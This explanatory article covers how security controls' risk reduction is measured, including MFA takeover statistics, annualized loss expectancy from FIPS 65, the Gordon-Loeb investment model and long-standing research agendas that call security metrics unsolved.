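# Measuring how much a security control reduces risk, and what the record implies for AI safeguards

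## What it means to measure a control's effect on risk

In information security, a control is any measure meant to lower the chance or the cost of a security incident, such as the takeover of an email account or the theft of a customer database. Passwords, software patches, backups and staff training are all controls. Controls for AI systems are usually called safeguards. Nobody can afford every control, so the people who buy, sell and regulate them want to know how much risk each one removes, and they have tried to quantify this for about half a century. An early attempt, a US federal formula from 1979, multiplied the cost of an event by its estimated frequency per year.

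Risk is most simply defined as the probability of a loss event multiplied by the size of the loss. Böhme, Laube and Riek (2019), in *A Fundamental Approach to Cyber Risk Analysis*, start from this definition but acknowledge that it reduces a range of possible losses to one yes-or-no event with a fixed loss, leaves out time, and does not distinguish a single loss from many losses with one cause. The definition is still good enough to describe a control's effect on risk, which is the expected loss without the control minus the expected loss with it, all else equal. "Expected" here means the average over many imagined repetitions of the same period. Moore (2024), in *Security Economics*, a guide for the UK's Cyber Security Body of Knowledge, notes that models of security spending typically define the benefit this way too.

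Multi-factor authentication (MFA) requires a second proof of identity on top of a password. In one form, the service texts a short code to the user's phone and the user types it in after the password, so a thief who has only the password can't log in. The value of MFA depends heavily on the base rate, which is how often a given kind of incident occurs in a defined population and period. Meyer, Burt and colleagues (2023), in *How effective is multifactor authentication at deterring cyberattacks?*, estimated base rates for Microsoft's commercial accounts, the kind that employers and universities issue. Over five months of 2022, attackers took over about 1.0071% of the accounts without MFA and 0.0079% of the accounts with it.

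For 10,000 accounts, that comes to about 101 takeovers compared with fewer than one. If each takeover cost $1,000 (an invented figure), the risk reduction would be about $99,900. Meyer and colleagues report the result as a 99.22% reduction, which is correct but easy to misuse, because converting a percentage into money requires the base rate. If attackers took over only one account in a million without the control, the same 99.22% reduction would save about $10.

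### Four questions about one login code

People who claim that a control "works" may mean that it is in place, that it stops an attack when one comes, that it leads to fewer incidents, or that it reduces losses. Each of these can be true without the next being true.

It is easiest to check whether a control is in place, and regulators mostly settle for that. Moore's explanation is that regulators can measure pollution but not security, so they prescribe controls in the hope that these correlate with security. Kim (2022) gave a figure of this kind in *Making you safer with 2SV*, announcing that Google had switched on two-step login for more than 150 million people. Such counts are proxy metrics, which stand in for risk because nobody observes risk directly. Even when a proxy rises or falls, it can be hard to tell whether risk has gone up or down. Jansen (2009), in *Directions in Security Metrics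 Research*, a report for the US standards agency NIST, gives the example of antivirus software catching more viruses. Attacks may be increasing, the software may be getting better, or the other defenses may be letting more through.

Two firms can also report having the same control but implement it very differently. *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?* (2024), a review of 18 studies of security controls, points out that one firm may require a second factor only from its network administrators and let logins last forever, while another requires it from more staff every day. Jansen makes a related distinction between correctness, which is whether a mechanism does exactly what its designers specified, and effectiveness, which includes how well it withstands attack. A system that always texts the right code to the right phone is correct, but it still fails if the user reads the code out to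 a criminal.

*Evaluating Login Challenges as a Defense Against Account Takeover* (Doerfler, Marincenko and colleagues, 2019) used Google's login records from early 2018 to measure how often attempts that could be attributed to hijackers got past an extra login challenge. Texted codes stopped 96% of attempts that began with phishing (tricking the user into giving up a password) and 76% of targeted attempts, in which an attacker pursues a particular person. The 76% rests on a few hundred attempts at most, because the full data included only 453 challenges to targeted attackers, spread over several types of challenge, compared with 50,867 to phishers and 300,000 to bots. Texted codes also stopped every bot, though some bots may only have been checking whether a password worked and never tried to beat the code.

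Meyer and colleagues ran a similar check on 7,861 Microsoft accounts that were protected by MFA and where attackers had tried a leaked password. Texted codes failed 1.66% of the time, and codes from an authenticator app failed about 1% of the time. So a texted code stops 76%, 96% or 98% of attacks depending on who is attacking, but none of these figures measures how many attacks occur. Google's *New research* (2019), a public summary of the Doerfler study, estimates that one user in a million faces targeted attacks.

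Incidents are hard to count because victims of a takeover often change their password and tell nobody, so Microsoft could not rely on reports. Its specialists reviewed a sample of suspicious sessions and confirmed 15,195 takeovers of accounts without MFA and 1,525 of accounts with it. Meyer and colleagues then used a method from epidemiology to scale up these counts, based on the estimated share of all takeovers that the review had caught, which was roughly 0.2% for accounts without MFA and 2.6% for accounts with it. This gave about 7.1 million takeovers without MFA and 59,000 with it. The confirmed cases differ by a factor of 10 and the final estimates by a factor of about 119, so much of the 99.22% figure comes from the scaling. The figure may still be right, but an error in either estimated share would change the result a lot.

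The measured effect also depends on whose incidents are counted. The same review reports that when the insurance broker Marsh compared eleven controls across whole organizations, MFA had the weakest association with fewer insurance claims. This could be because some organizations left accounts without MFA, and an intruder may need only one such account, or because Marsh's clients face more capable attackers.

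Losses are the least studied outcome. Apart from work on share prices, Moore finds very few studies that use financial loss as the outcome, and he calls the effect of security investment on financial harm a largely open empirical question. Incident counts are a poor substitute for losses. If a firm suffers 1,000 account takeovers a year at $100 each and one theft of $1 million, a control that stops every takeover but does not stop the theft cuts incidents by 99.9% and losses by 9%.

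### The unseen counterfactual

Risk reduction is defined with "all else equal", and most of the difficulty in measuring it comes from that condition. The counterfactual is what would have happened to the same organization without the control. An organization either had the control last year or did not, so only one of the two outcomes can be observed, and every estimate substitutes something else for the other.

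The meaning of Google's figure for two-step login depends on the comparison behind it. Kim reports a 50% decrease in compromised accounts "among those users" whom Google enrolled, which reads like a comparison of the same people before and after. 9to5Google (2022) quotes the company's figure as "compared to those not enrolled", which compares two groups. A before-and-after comparison would wrongly attribute to two-step login any fall in attacks that would have happened anyway, while a comparison between groups would do the same with any other difference between the people Google enrolled and those it did not. Kim's post names neither the comparison group nor the period, so readers cannot tell which error might affect the figure.

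The meaning of "without the control" at Google is also unclear. The company challenged suspicious logins on ordinary accounts, so accounts without two-step login probably already had some of its protection. This may partly explain why Google found 50% where Microsoft found 99%.

Microsoft's comparison has the second weakness. Organizations that turn on MFA may well take other sensible precautions that also reduce takeovers. The bias can also run the other way. Moore notes that firms that spend more on security often suffer more attacks, since valuable targets attract both spending and criminals, and Woods and Böhme, in *SoK*, show how simple statistical relationships produce spurious results of this sort. Assigning the control at random would deal with the problem, as it does in medicine, but *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?* found no randomized trial among its studies.

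### Attackers who adapt

An adaptive adversary is an attacker who changes target or method in response to a control. Attackers adapted early to codes sent by text message. Google describes phishing pages that check a stolen password in real time and then ask the victim for the code. The groups behind some of these attacks charged about $750 to break into one account and kept trying for a month or more. A measured success rate therefore shows how well a control worked against the methods attackers used during the study, and a widely adopted control gives attackers a reason to find other methods.

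Attackers may respond to a control by moving to other victims or methods, which is called displacement. Total damage can then grow even if the control keeps its success rate. This may have happened with European payments. Since 2020, EU law has required strong customer authentication, a second proof of identity for electronic payments, according to the European Central Bank (ECB, 2025). In a joint report with the ECB, the European Banking Authority (EBA) found that the requirement remains effective against the frauds it was designed for. Yet the value of payment fraud rose from €3.5 billion in 2023 to €4.2 billion in 2024, and criminals are increasingly manipulating payers (EBA, 2025). In these scams, customers authenticate correctly and still send money to criminals (Payment Expert, 2025). Such scams made up more than half the value of fraudulent credit transfers in 2024.

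These figures do not prove that authentication pushed fraudsters toward manipulation. Fraud stayed at about 0.002% of the value of transactions, and it might have been much higher without the requirement. But someone who knew only that the login step was still working would have missed the losses through manipulation.

Displacement also biases comparisons between protected and unprotected groups. If thieves turned away from protected accounts go after unprotected ones, the gap between the groups widens and overstates the total benefit. Moore describes an opposite effect, in which each firm that holds out against ransomware slightly lowers the risk to all other firms because fewer successful gangs remain. The comparison then understates the benefit. A government setting rules for everyone should care which effect is larger, though a firm buying a control for itself may not.

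### The arithmetic of rare events

Microsoft could estimate takeover rates because takeovers are common. The incidents people fear most are rare, and often none have been recorded. An empty record still provides some information, and the amount is easy to calculate.

Suppose serious incidents arrive independently at a constant average rate of *r* per year. The chance of seeing none in *T* years is then e^(−*rT*). This chance is 5% when *rT* = ln 20, which is almost exactly 3, so *r* = 3/*T*. If the true rate were higher, the chance of seeing no incidents in *T* years would be less than 5%. Statisticians call 3/*T* the 95% upper bound on the rate.

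Ten years without an incident give an upper bound of 0.3 incidents a year, so the record is still compatible with an incident roughly every three years. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 1,000 a year takes about 3,000 years without an incident, or about 4,700 years if one occurs. Observing 300 organizations for ten years also gives 3,000 years of data, but pooling them works only if the organizations are similar and do not fail together through shared software.

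The bound also applies to the rate of disasters with the control in place, not to the control's effect on that rate. Suppose a disaster happens on average once a century without the control and once every two centuries with it. The chance of no disaster in a decade is about 90% without the control and 95% with it, so a firm that buys the control and then has no disaster for ten years has learned almost nothing about whether it works.

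The same reasoning applies to attempts instead of years, so no failures in *n* independent attempts gives an upper bound of about 3/*n* on the failure rate. Google reports that no users who relied exclusively on security keys, small devices that prove identity at login, fell victim to targeted phishing during its study. The post does not give the number of these users who were targeted. The upper bound would be about 10% if there were 30 and about 0.1% if there were 3,000.

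All of this assumes a constant rate, but adaptive adversaries attack more or less often depending on what they know and want. A system may go years without an attack because nobody capable has tried, and then the rate jumps because someone finds a flaw or the data behind the system becomes worth stealing. Data from the earlier years reflects only the old rate. Böhme and colleagues therefore think probabilities suit opportunistic attackers, who send the same attack to everyone, better than targeted ones, for whom they recommend worst-case analysis and game theory. The defended system also changes, and they point out that short product life cycles leave little time to collect data on any one version.

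*Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?* accepts that old data may mislead once adversaries change their behavior, but adds that patching and reducing the number of exposed systems are decades-old measures that still rank as the most effective. Assuming a roughly constant rate is probably tolerable for bots that try millions of stolen passwords. The assumption is least safe for rare, deliberate attacks on valuable targets, which are the cases where people most often cite a record of few or no incidents.

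### What to ask of a claimed reduction

An estimate of a control's effect is hard to judge without knowing what its authors measured, what they assumed, and who could have proved them wrong. The measured part of Microsoft's 99.22% figure is 16,720 confirmed account takeovers. Meyer and colleagues assumed that their multipliers were right and that accounts with and without MFA would otherwise have been taken over at the same rate. Only someone with Microsoft's account logs could have proved them wrong, and all six authors worked for Microsoft, which sells the login service they studied.

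## Annualized loss expectancy, the 1979 formula and its decline

The 1979 formula grew out of about a decade of attempts to quantify computer risk. In 1967 a panel of the Defense Science Board, which advises the US military, remarked that the risk of a computer system was hard to measure. Rein Turn and Norman Shapiro, researchers at the RAND Corporation, developed formal expressions for it. Deaver-Vazquez (2024), in *Module 1*, the opening chapter of a textbook on quantifying cyber risk, reports that these were of little use because there was little data to put into them. At a workshop in 1972, a working group that included Turn drew on ideas from another member, Robert Courtney of IBM. It proposed estimating the probability and cost of six events: the destruction, disclosure or modification of data, each either deliberate or accidental.

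In July 1978, the White House Office of Management and Budget required federal agencies to analyze the risks to their computer systems. Reed had already written up an interim method for the National Bureau of Standards (now NIST) in *Automatic Data Processing Risk Analysis* (1977), which asked users to report difficulties and successes. The Bureau published the final version, *Guideline for Automatic Data Processing Risk Analysis*, on August 1, 1979, as Federal Information Processing Standard 65 (FIPS 65). The guideline credits the procedure to Courtney. The Bureau left the method optional because it thought that risk analysis was still evolving and that a single compulsory method would hold it back.

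### Impact times frequency, in powers of ten

A team of the agency's own staff first lists the threats to the agency's computer center, the cost of replacing its equipment and data, and the security measures it already has. For each of the agency's applications, the team then estimates how much the agency would lose if someone destroyed, altered or disclosed the data, or if processing stopped, and how often each of these would happen.

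Both estimates go onto a scale of powers of ten. The impact index *i* runs from 1 for $10 to 8 for $100 million, so the impact is 10^*i* dollars. The frequency index *f* runs from 1 for once in 300 years to 8 for 100 times a day, and the frequency is 10^(*f*−3)/3 per year. Multiplying the two gives the annual loss expectancy, which later writers often call annualized loss expectancy (ALE):

ALE = 10^(*f*+*i*−3) / 3

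The 3 comes from treating 1,000 days as three years.

The Bureau illustrates the method with an imaginary agency in Kansas that loses or ruins about 400 tape and disk files a year through mislabeling and mishandling. That is roughly once a day, so *f* = 6. If each lost file costs $100 to replace (an invented figure), *i* = 2 and the ALE is 10^5/3, or about $33,000, which the printed table rounds to $30,000. Multiplying 400 by $100 gives $40,000. The Bureau thought such differences didn't matter because an estimate within a factor of ten was accurate enough in most cases. It also thought people would find it easier to estimate an order of magnitude than an exact price for something like a ruined career.

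The rounding can cause larger errors than this. Rounding to the nearest power of ten can raise or lower a number by a factor of up to about 3.2. If impact and frequency are both rounded that far in the same direction, the ALE will be about ten times too high or too low, even if the team's original estimates were exactly right.

### Guessing frequencies that have no history

The Kansas agency has a record of its power cuts, air-conditioning breakdowns and lost tapes, so its team can count them. The frequency of deliberate attacks is harder to estimate. For example, one of the agency's applications produces a monthly report that could move the stock market if it leaked early. The agency knows of no leak so far, but the team still has to enter a frequency for one.

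The Bureau expected teams to find this impossible at first and told them to use common sense. In its example, a payment system has good controls over the number and total value of the checks it issues, but between 100 and 1,000 people may know that they could change a recipient's address and cash the diverted checks without much risk of detection. The Bureau reasons that this should happen much more often than once in 30 years and probably much less often than once in ten days, which leaves once in three years or once in 100 days. The team should choose once in three years if one or two hundred people know about the weakness, and once in 100 days if the number is nearer a thousand or if managers tolerate some dishonesty.

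The choice changes the ALE tenfold. If each theft costs $10,000 (again an invented figure), the table gives $3,000 a year for one theft every three years and $30,000 for one every 100 days. Both frequencies imply about one theft a year for every few hundred people who know of the weakness. This rate is the example's main assumption, but the Bureau neither states it nor offers data for it.

The Bureau also told teams to ignore their existing protection when they estimated losses. Accounting for it would require "efficacy judgments", which the Bureau postponed to the later stage of choosing safeguards. This makes the frequencies even harder to estimate, because the Kansas agency's records come from a building with guards, badges and sprinklers, and its team has to guess the frequency of every threat in the same building without them. The Bureau's own check example breaks the rule, since it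 counts the payment system's existing controls.

### Two safeguards that overlap

The procedure ends with a matrix of threats and safeguards, which contains the postponed judgments. Each cell holds the estimated reduction in ALE, the annual cost of the safeguard, and the saving, which is the reduction minus the cost. In the Bureau's example, measure A reduces losses from three threats by $20,000, $10,000 and $4,000, or $34,000 in total. It costs $10,000, so it saves $24,000. Measure B reduces losses from four threats by $42,000 and costs $17,000, so it saves $25,000.

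The two savings add up to $49,000, but the Bureau gives $31,000 for both measures together and calls it an ALE reduction. That label cannot be right, because A alone reduces the ALE by $34,000 and B alone by $42,000, and adding a second safeguard should not make the reduction smaller. The $31,000 fits the other figures only as a saving after costs. Adding back the measures' $27,000 cost gives $58,000 of prevented losses, $18,000 less than the $76,000 that A and B prevent separately. The difference is overlap, meaning losses that either measure would have prevented on its own.

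| | Losses prevented per year | Annual cost | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| A alone | $34,000 | $10,000 | $24,000 |
| B alone | $42,000 | $17,000 | $25,000 |
| Both, if nothing overlaps | $76,000 | $27,000 | $49,000 |
| Both, with the overlap the Bureau's figure implies | $58,000 | $27,000 | $31,000 |
| Both, if A prevents nothing that B misses | $42,000 | $27,000 | $15,000 |

The wrong label seems to have affected the Bureau's advice. The Bureau remarks that spending $10,000 on A adds only $6,000 to the saving from B, and suggests that agencies with less sensitive systems might do without A. But the $6,000 is what remains after paying for A, so an agency that goes by expected losses should buy it. A would lose $4,000 a year only if the $6,000 were the reduction in losses before subtracting A's cost.

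Whether A is worth buying depends on how much it overlaps with B. An agency that already has B would gain $24,000 a year from A if the two didn't overlap, and would lose $10,000 if A prevented nothing that B missed. The Bureau doesn't explain how it arrived at a figure in between. Suppose a threat costs $40,000 a year and each of two safeguards, used alone, stops half of the incidents. That isn't enough information to calculate how much they save together, which is $20,000 if they stop the same incidents, $40,000 if they stop different ones, and $30,000 if they work independently.

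The Bureau gives no basis for the individual reductions either. It offers no method for estimating them and adds that great precision is unnecessary, so readers of FIPS 65 have to estimate for themselves how much risk a safeguard removes. The Bureau also asserts that procedural controls combined with physical barriers give the most security for the least money, which may well be true, but it gives no evidence.

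### From guideline to textbook formula

Slayton's *Measuring Risk* (2015), a history of the debate over risk analysis in the 1970s and 1980s, reports that federal regulators valued it because they associated it with objectivity, control and efficiency, while many practitioners disputed that it was worth doing. The method spread anyway. Soo Hoo's *How Much Is Enough?* notes that the proceedings of a 1988 workshop held by people who built risk models contain several methods based on ALE. It also lists three commercial software packages that still used ALE in the early 2000s, and observes that many people treated ALE as a standard although it never became one.

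Soo Hoo was harsher about these early modelers in the abstract of his longer working paper, also called *How Much Is Enough?* (2000). He described them as stuck in "assessment, disagreement, and gridlock" and blamed their binary view of security. Professional risk managers then took over, using non-quantitative methods that others had developed because organizations found the early tools hard to adopt. Soo Hoo thought these methods were a temporary solution because they could not determine how much security was enough either.

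NIST withdrew FIPS 65 on August 25, 1995, according to its *Withdrawn FIPS Listed by Number* (2016). It withdrew at least eight other documents the same day, including guidelines on selecting data entry equipment and documenting computer programs, so it may have been clearing out old publications rather than rejecting ALE. NIST did not withdraw an older companion, the National Bureau of Standards' *Guidelines for Automatic Data Processing Physical Security and Risk Management*, until 2005, by which time it had a newer guide to replace it.

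The formula is still taught, though the guideline is no longer in effect. *Invitation to Cybersecurity*, a textbook, teaches students to calculate the ALE before and after adding a control and to reject the control if it costs more than the difference. That difference is the risk reduction by definition, so students still need a way to find the ALE with the control in place. FAIR, a 2006 successor to ALE, breaks the estimates into smaller parts.

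### One number for two kinds of loss

Soo Hoo's main objection to ALE is that it combines frequency and impact into a single figure, which hides the difference between frequent small losses and rare disasters. In the Bureau's table, a $10 loss that happens 100 times a day and a $100 million loss that happens once in 300 years both have an ALE of $300,000. An agency with the $10 losses can budget for them because they add up to about the same amount every year, but an agency exposed to the $100 million loss will probably lose nothing for decades and may then face a loss it can't cover.

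ALE also doesn't show how easily a control's effect can be measured. By the formula, a control that halves either loss is worth $150,000 a year. With 36,500 small losses a year, the owner can see within days whether a control on them works, but a decade without the rare disaster provides almost no evidence about whether a control on it works.

Soo Hoo proposed keeping possible outcomes and their likelihoods separate, and using probability distributions to show the uncertainty in each estimate. An analyst would start with a simple model and add detail only where it could affect the decision. When he applied this approach to public data about computer crime, he found that the reported risks justified only the cheapest additional safeguards. Companies and government agencies that had been slow to invest in security might therefore have been right.

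He wrote that the model showed this "quite convincingly", but a few sentences later he called the conclusion "very weak". The data were anecdotal, and many experts thought they understated both the extent and the consequences of computer crime. Understated losses are a serious problem for such a model because a safeguard can't save more than the losses it is meant to prevent. If losses are estimated at $10,000 a year, even a perfect safeguard appears to be worth at most $10,000 a year, but if the true losses are ten times higher, a safeguard that stops only half of them is worth $50,000 a year.

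Soo Hoo expected insurers to supply the missing data. Companies were reluctant to share what they knew, but they would have to report incidents to claim on their policies. Insurers could then build actuarial tables of the frequency and size of losses, and measures of how well safeguards work would follow. He called these advances "inescapable". He also expected pressure from the courts. Under a test that Judge Learned Hand set out in 1947, a party is negligent if it failed to take precautions that would have cost less than the probability of an injury multiplied by its size, so firms would want figures to show that they had spent enough. His forecast about insurers can now be checked against more than two decades of cyber insurance.

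### The Gordon-Loeb model

Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, asked how much a firm should spend on protecting a set of information, such as a customer list. An attack comes with probability *t*. If the firm spends nothing extra, the attack succeeds with probability *v* and costs the firm λ. Writing *L* for *t*λ, the expected loss is *vL*. If the firm spends an amount *z*, the probability that an attack succeeds falls to *S*(*z*, *v*), which they call the security breach probability function. The firm should choose the *z* that maximizes the losses avoided minus the money spent:

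(*v* − *S*(*z*, *v*))*L* − *z*

Gordon and Loeb assume that spending nothing leaves the probability of a breach at *v*, that perfectly safe information stays safe, and that each extra dollar lowers the probability by less than the dollar before. They also assume that with enough money the firm can bring the probability as close to zero as it likes. To get a numerical result, they had to choose particular functions for the probability after spending *z*. They chose two families, *v*/(α*z*+1)^β and *v*^(α*z*+1), where α and β describe how productive the spending is. In both families, the best amount to spend is never more than 1/*e*, or about 37%, of the expected loss, and in most cases it is much lower.

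Willemson, in *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment* (2006), mentions a simpler function with the same 37% limit, *S* = *ve*^(−*kz*), in which each dollar removes a fixed percentage of the remaining risk. The firm should stop spending when another dollar saves exactly one dollar, which happens when *kvLe*^(−*kz*) = 1, or *z* = ln(*kvL*)/*k*. As a share of the expected loss *vL*, this spending is ln(*x*)/*x*, where *x* = *kvL*. The share is largest at *x* = *e*, where it equals 1/*e*, or about 37%.

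A firm can't work out its budget from this limit. Suppose its expected loss is $1 million. If each $100,000 spent halves the remaining risk, it should spend about $279,000. If halving the risk takes $255,000, it should spend about $368,000, which is the maximum. If halving the risk takes $700,000, it should spend nothing. The budget depends on how much risk a given amount of money removes. That quantity is in dispute, and Gordon and Loeb's model takes it as an input.

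Gordon and Loeb's advice on where to spend depends on the same input. They are known for suggesting that a firm may do better to protect information of medium vulnerability than its most vulnerable information. This follows from the family *v*^(α*z*+1). If the firm spends enough to make α*z* equal to 1, the probability of a breach falls from 50% to 25%, but only from 99% to 98%. In the other family, with β = 1, the same spending halves both probabilities, and the firm should spend the most on its most vulnerable information. Gordon and Loeb acknowledge that both patterns are possible. Willemson sees no reason to think that either family describes how the vulnerability of any real system falls.

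The Robert H. Smith School of Business (2007), where Gordon and Loeb worked, states that tests in several settings have at least partially confirmed the model. If a test found that firms spend roughly as the model recommends, that would be evidence of how firms behave, but not that their spending lowers the chance of a breach as the model assumes.

### Breaking the 37% limit

Gordon and Loeb left open whether the limit held for every function that met their conditions. Kjell Hausken found the first counterexamples in 2006, but according to Willemson he changed the conditions considerably, for instance by dropping the requirement of diminishing returns. Willemson kept to the original conditions and still found functions for which a firm should spend almost 50% of its expected loss. He could bring that share arbitrarily close to 100% by relaxing a requirement about how smooth the function is.

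For example, suppose risk falls in a straight line as spending rises, and $990,000 buys complete protection against an expected loss of $1 million. Each dollar spent then reduces the expected loss by slightly more than a dollar, so the firm should spend the whole $990,000. Willemson's functions can come arbitrarily close to this straight line.

According to *SECAdvisor* (2023), a paper on a planning tool that uses the model, the 37% rule holds if the function is log-convex, meaning that each extra dollar removes at most the same percentage of the remaining risk as the dollar before. Real controls may not behave this way. If an intruder needs only one account without multi-factor authentication, protecting the last few accounts could remove a larger share of the remaining risk than protecting the first few thousand.

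The model also holds the probability of an attack fixed, so attackers don't respond to what the firm does. *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (2022) adds a rational attacker and finds that the defender's best choice may then be to spend as much as the entire potential loss. The spending recommended by the Gordon-Loeb model is too low for a broad range of vulnerabilities. Researchers still build on the model. *A stochastic Gordon-Loeb model for optimal cybersecurity investment under clustered attacks* (2025) starts from the original model and its 37% result and extends it to attacks that come in clusters.

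Gordon and Loeb exclude national assets and any loss that could be catastrophic from their model, because they assume that the firm cares only about averages, which they consider unrealistic when a single loss could be ruinous. So the model doesn't solve Soo Hoo's problem with rare disasters either.

### What a rough number can settle

There is still a reasonable case for making the estimates. Soo Hoo points out that an organization always has some policy, even if it is to do nothing, and that any policy involves beliefs about how likely and how costly incidents are. Writing these beliefs down lets others challenge them. Similarly, the Bureau told teams to record the *i* and *f* behind every ALE, since otherwise nobody could reconstruct where the figure came from. Slayton, as Deaver-Vazquez summarizes her view, thinks the most valuable part of the exercise is what people learn about their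 own systems. She considers a simple order-of-magnitude method a viable alternative to automated tools, which appeal to people who would rather not learn about their weaknesses.

A rough number can also be enough to make a decision if large errors wouldn't change it. If the ALE is $300,000 and a control costs $1,000 a year, the control would still cover its cost even if the ALE were a hundred times too high and the control prevented only a third of the losses. The Kansas agency, for example, keeps some rarely used planning files online all day. The Bureau estimates that making them available only on request would avoid an exposure of several million dollars for little more than the cost of a review.

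If the control costs $100,000 instead, it has to prevent at least a third of the losses to be worth buying. That assumes the ALE is right, but rounding alone could have made it ten times too high. The choice between measures A and B is even closer, because their savings differ by $1,000 a year, far too little to detect with estimates this rough.

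## Research agendas that named security metrics an unsolved problem

FIPS 65 left agencies to estimate how much risk each safeguard would remove. Two years after NIST withdrew it, the INFOSEC Research Council, a group of the US government's main sponsors of information security research, began a list of the field's unsolved problems that included "metrics for security". The council's members have included the CIA, the Department of Defense and NIST.

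Sources disagree about when this first list appeared. The National Academies' *Cyber Hard Problems* (2025) gives 1995. *Infosec Research Council Hard Problems List* (Maughan, 2006), a presentation by a Department of Homeland Security official, dates the Council's founding to 1996, the workshops that led to the list to 1997 and 1998, and its publication to 1999. The INFOSEC Research Council's *Hard Problem List* (2005), the successor to the first list, also says that work began in 1997 and that the list was released in 1999. The 1995 date is almost certainly a mistake.

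In 2005 the Council reviewed the twelve problems on its first list and reported progress on most of them. Secure communications systems were on sale, for example, and experimental intrusion detectors caught many attacks that earlier ones had missed. Metrics remained hard. The Council did not say what target the original metrics problem had set, so it is unclear what would have counted as success. It explained the difficulty by noting that a product in use is very different from the same product with no users, applications or network connection.

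### Matching finance within ten years

In November 2003 the Computing Research Association, which represents academic, government and industrial research groups, brought 50 experts to Virginia to set "grand challenges" for computer security. DeMillo and Spafford, who chaired the group, recall in *Grand Challenges in Trustworthy Computing at 20* (2024) that it wanted every challenge to have a time frame and a criterion of success, so that people could tell whether the field had met it. One of the four challenges was to develop, within ten years, quantitative methods for managing information risk that were as good as those for managing financial risk.

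The INFOSEC Research Council endorsed this goal in its 2005 list. The eighth problem was "enterprise-level security metrics", meaning measures for a whole organization instead of a single product. The Council wanted executives to be able to say how secure their organization was, whether it had improved over the past year and how it compared with its peers. It also wanted them to know how much a new tool or practice would change their security, which amounts to measuring a control's effect.

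The Council doubted that finance would be a good model for security metrics, despite the appeal of its standard figures for comparing investments, such as expected return. Financial models mostly deal with quantities that vary smoothly, while changing a single bit in a program can make a very secure system completely insecure. The Council also considered percentage ratings of security meaningless, because 99% can become 0% as soon as someone publishes an attack.

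An organization's own incident records can mislead it too. Suppose a firm suffers 100 intrusions in a year and notices 20 of them. It then buys better defenses, including better monitoring, and the next year it suffers 60 intrusions and notices 45. Intrusions have fallen by 40%, but recorded intrusions have more than doubled. The firm can't correct for this because it doesn't know what share of intrusions it noticed in either year. Microsoft faced the same problem in its study of MFA and had to estimate the share.

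The Council listed further obstacles. Organizations don't like to share information about attacks, and measurements of individual components usually don't add up to a measurement of the whole organization. Developers also tend to tune their systems to the metric an evaluator uses, while evaluators overlook flaws that the metric doesn't cover.

In 2023 DeMillo and Spafford asked the original participants to grade the field's progress on the four challenges. Many replied that it had met none of them. According to Georgia Tech's *Pass or Fail?*, a news article about the exercise, the final grades were a B−, an F, a D and, for risk management, an "incomplete". Customers still didn't know how much protection they got for each dollar. An "incomplete" seems lenient, because the goal was set for ten years and twenty had passed. The article also describes the economics of cybersecurity as unexplored,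 which is an exaggeration given the work on the Gordon-Loeb model.

### Ratings that depend on the rater

In a 2009 NIST report on security metrics, Jansen reviewed four major schemes for assessing security, from a 1985 US Defense Department standard to the international Common Criteria, and concluded that each had achieved only limited success. He wrote that a basic requirement for a useful measurement is that it should give the same result when different competent evaluators make it independently and when the same evaluators repeat it.

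Evaluators typically used their expertise and intuition to rate a system's security as low, medium or high, then recorded the rating as 1, 2 or 3. These numbers rank systems but don't measure the differences between them, so an organization that moves from 1 to 2 after buying a control can't convert that change into losses avoided. Even penetration tests, in which experts try to break into a system, may give different results depending on who does the testing.

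Ratings also become outdated. People learn more about a system's weaknesses over time, often because someone attacks it or a similar system, so an early rating tends to look too favorable later. Software updates can fix known weaknesses, but evaluators then have a different system to assess.

Jansen was still somewhat hopeful. People could say that one thing was warmer than another long before they could measure temperature, and he thought security measurement might develop in the same way. His suggestions for research included collecting and analyzing historical data, and designing components from the start to be easy to measure.

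DHS was still funding work on the Council's eighth problem in 2016. DHS's *Enterprise Level Security Metrics and Usability*, a web page from that period, says that effective metrics have "proven difficult" to define and that researchers have struggled to agree on meaningful ones. One project at George Mason University was developing metrics for attack graphs, which map the steps an intruder could take through a network. Another at the University of Illinois was building a tool to measure compliance and the depth of an organization's defenses. Both could help an administrator find weak points, but using their results to estimate a reduction in losses would require separate evidence that networks with better scores suffer less harm.

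### Why cyber risk is called non-stochastic

The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, published a new list of ten problems in 2025 and put "risk assessment and trust" first. They found "few predictive security metrics that are reliable, quantifiable, and repeatable". They contrasted security with a rope, whose strength an engineer can predict with a model and then check by pulling on it. They also warned that easily measured properties, such as a system's speed, can distract people from its security.

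The new list is less ambitious than the old one. The National Academies ask how people can assess risk better, but set no deadline and no benchmark such as finance. They want vendors to disclose more about their products and outside experts to examine the evidence. They think people can't reliably judge a product's security by testing it without seeing inside it, or by checking only that its developers followed a good process.

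The National Academies call cyber risk "non-stochastic", unlike the risks that insurers normally price from data. A stochastic process involves chance, such as the failure of a rope with random defects. The Academies explain that security differs from most engineering because it always has to anticipate a capable adversary with a motive to defeat it.

For example, suppose a building has 1,000 doors and one of them has a broken lock. Someone who tries one door at random has a 1 in 1,000 chance of getting in, and an insurer with enough records could work out that rate. A burglar who checks every door gets in every time. Nobody can therefore calculate the chance of a break-in from the number of broken locks without knowing what the burglar will do.

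The National Academies add two complications: organizations may unknowingly depend on the same component, so their failures are not independent, and attackers keep their capabilities secret. A sophisticated attacker may even understand a system better than its operators do.

Taken literally, "non-stochastic" is too strong. *Counting the Costs* (Scott, 2025), a paper for the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, calls incidents "probabilistic" because a careful firm may face an exceptionally skilled attacker while a careless firm gets lucky. An outsider who doesn't know what attackers will do can still express that uncertainty as a probability, and Microsoft's takeover rates show that this can work for common attacks. Using a past rate to predict future attacks is harder, because attackers adapt.

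### A dispute over outcome measures

Two US government offices disagreed in 2024 about whether anyone could measure the results of security policy: the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD), which coordinates the national cybersecurity strategy, and the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress. In *Cybersecurity* (2024), GAO criticized the 2023 strategy and its plan of 69 initiatives for not fully describing how the government would measure outcomes or what the work would cost. In September 2023, GAO had already asked for outcome measures for eight of the initiatives.

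ONCD's staff told the auditors that developing outcome measures was not realistic yet. Scott quotes the office's reply that such measures "do not currently exist in the cybersecurity field in general", and he agrees. GAO disagreed, noting that the Treasury already collected data on the number and dollar value of ransomware incidents. The reported total for 2021 was about $886 million. ONCD accepted the recommendation to develop outcome measures but rejected the one on estimating costs.

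GAO's example shows that the government can count some losses, but not that it can tell how its policies affected them. If the total fell to $600 million the following year, a policy might have worked, but victims might also have reported fewer losses or criminals might have switched to other kinds of fraud.

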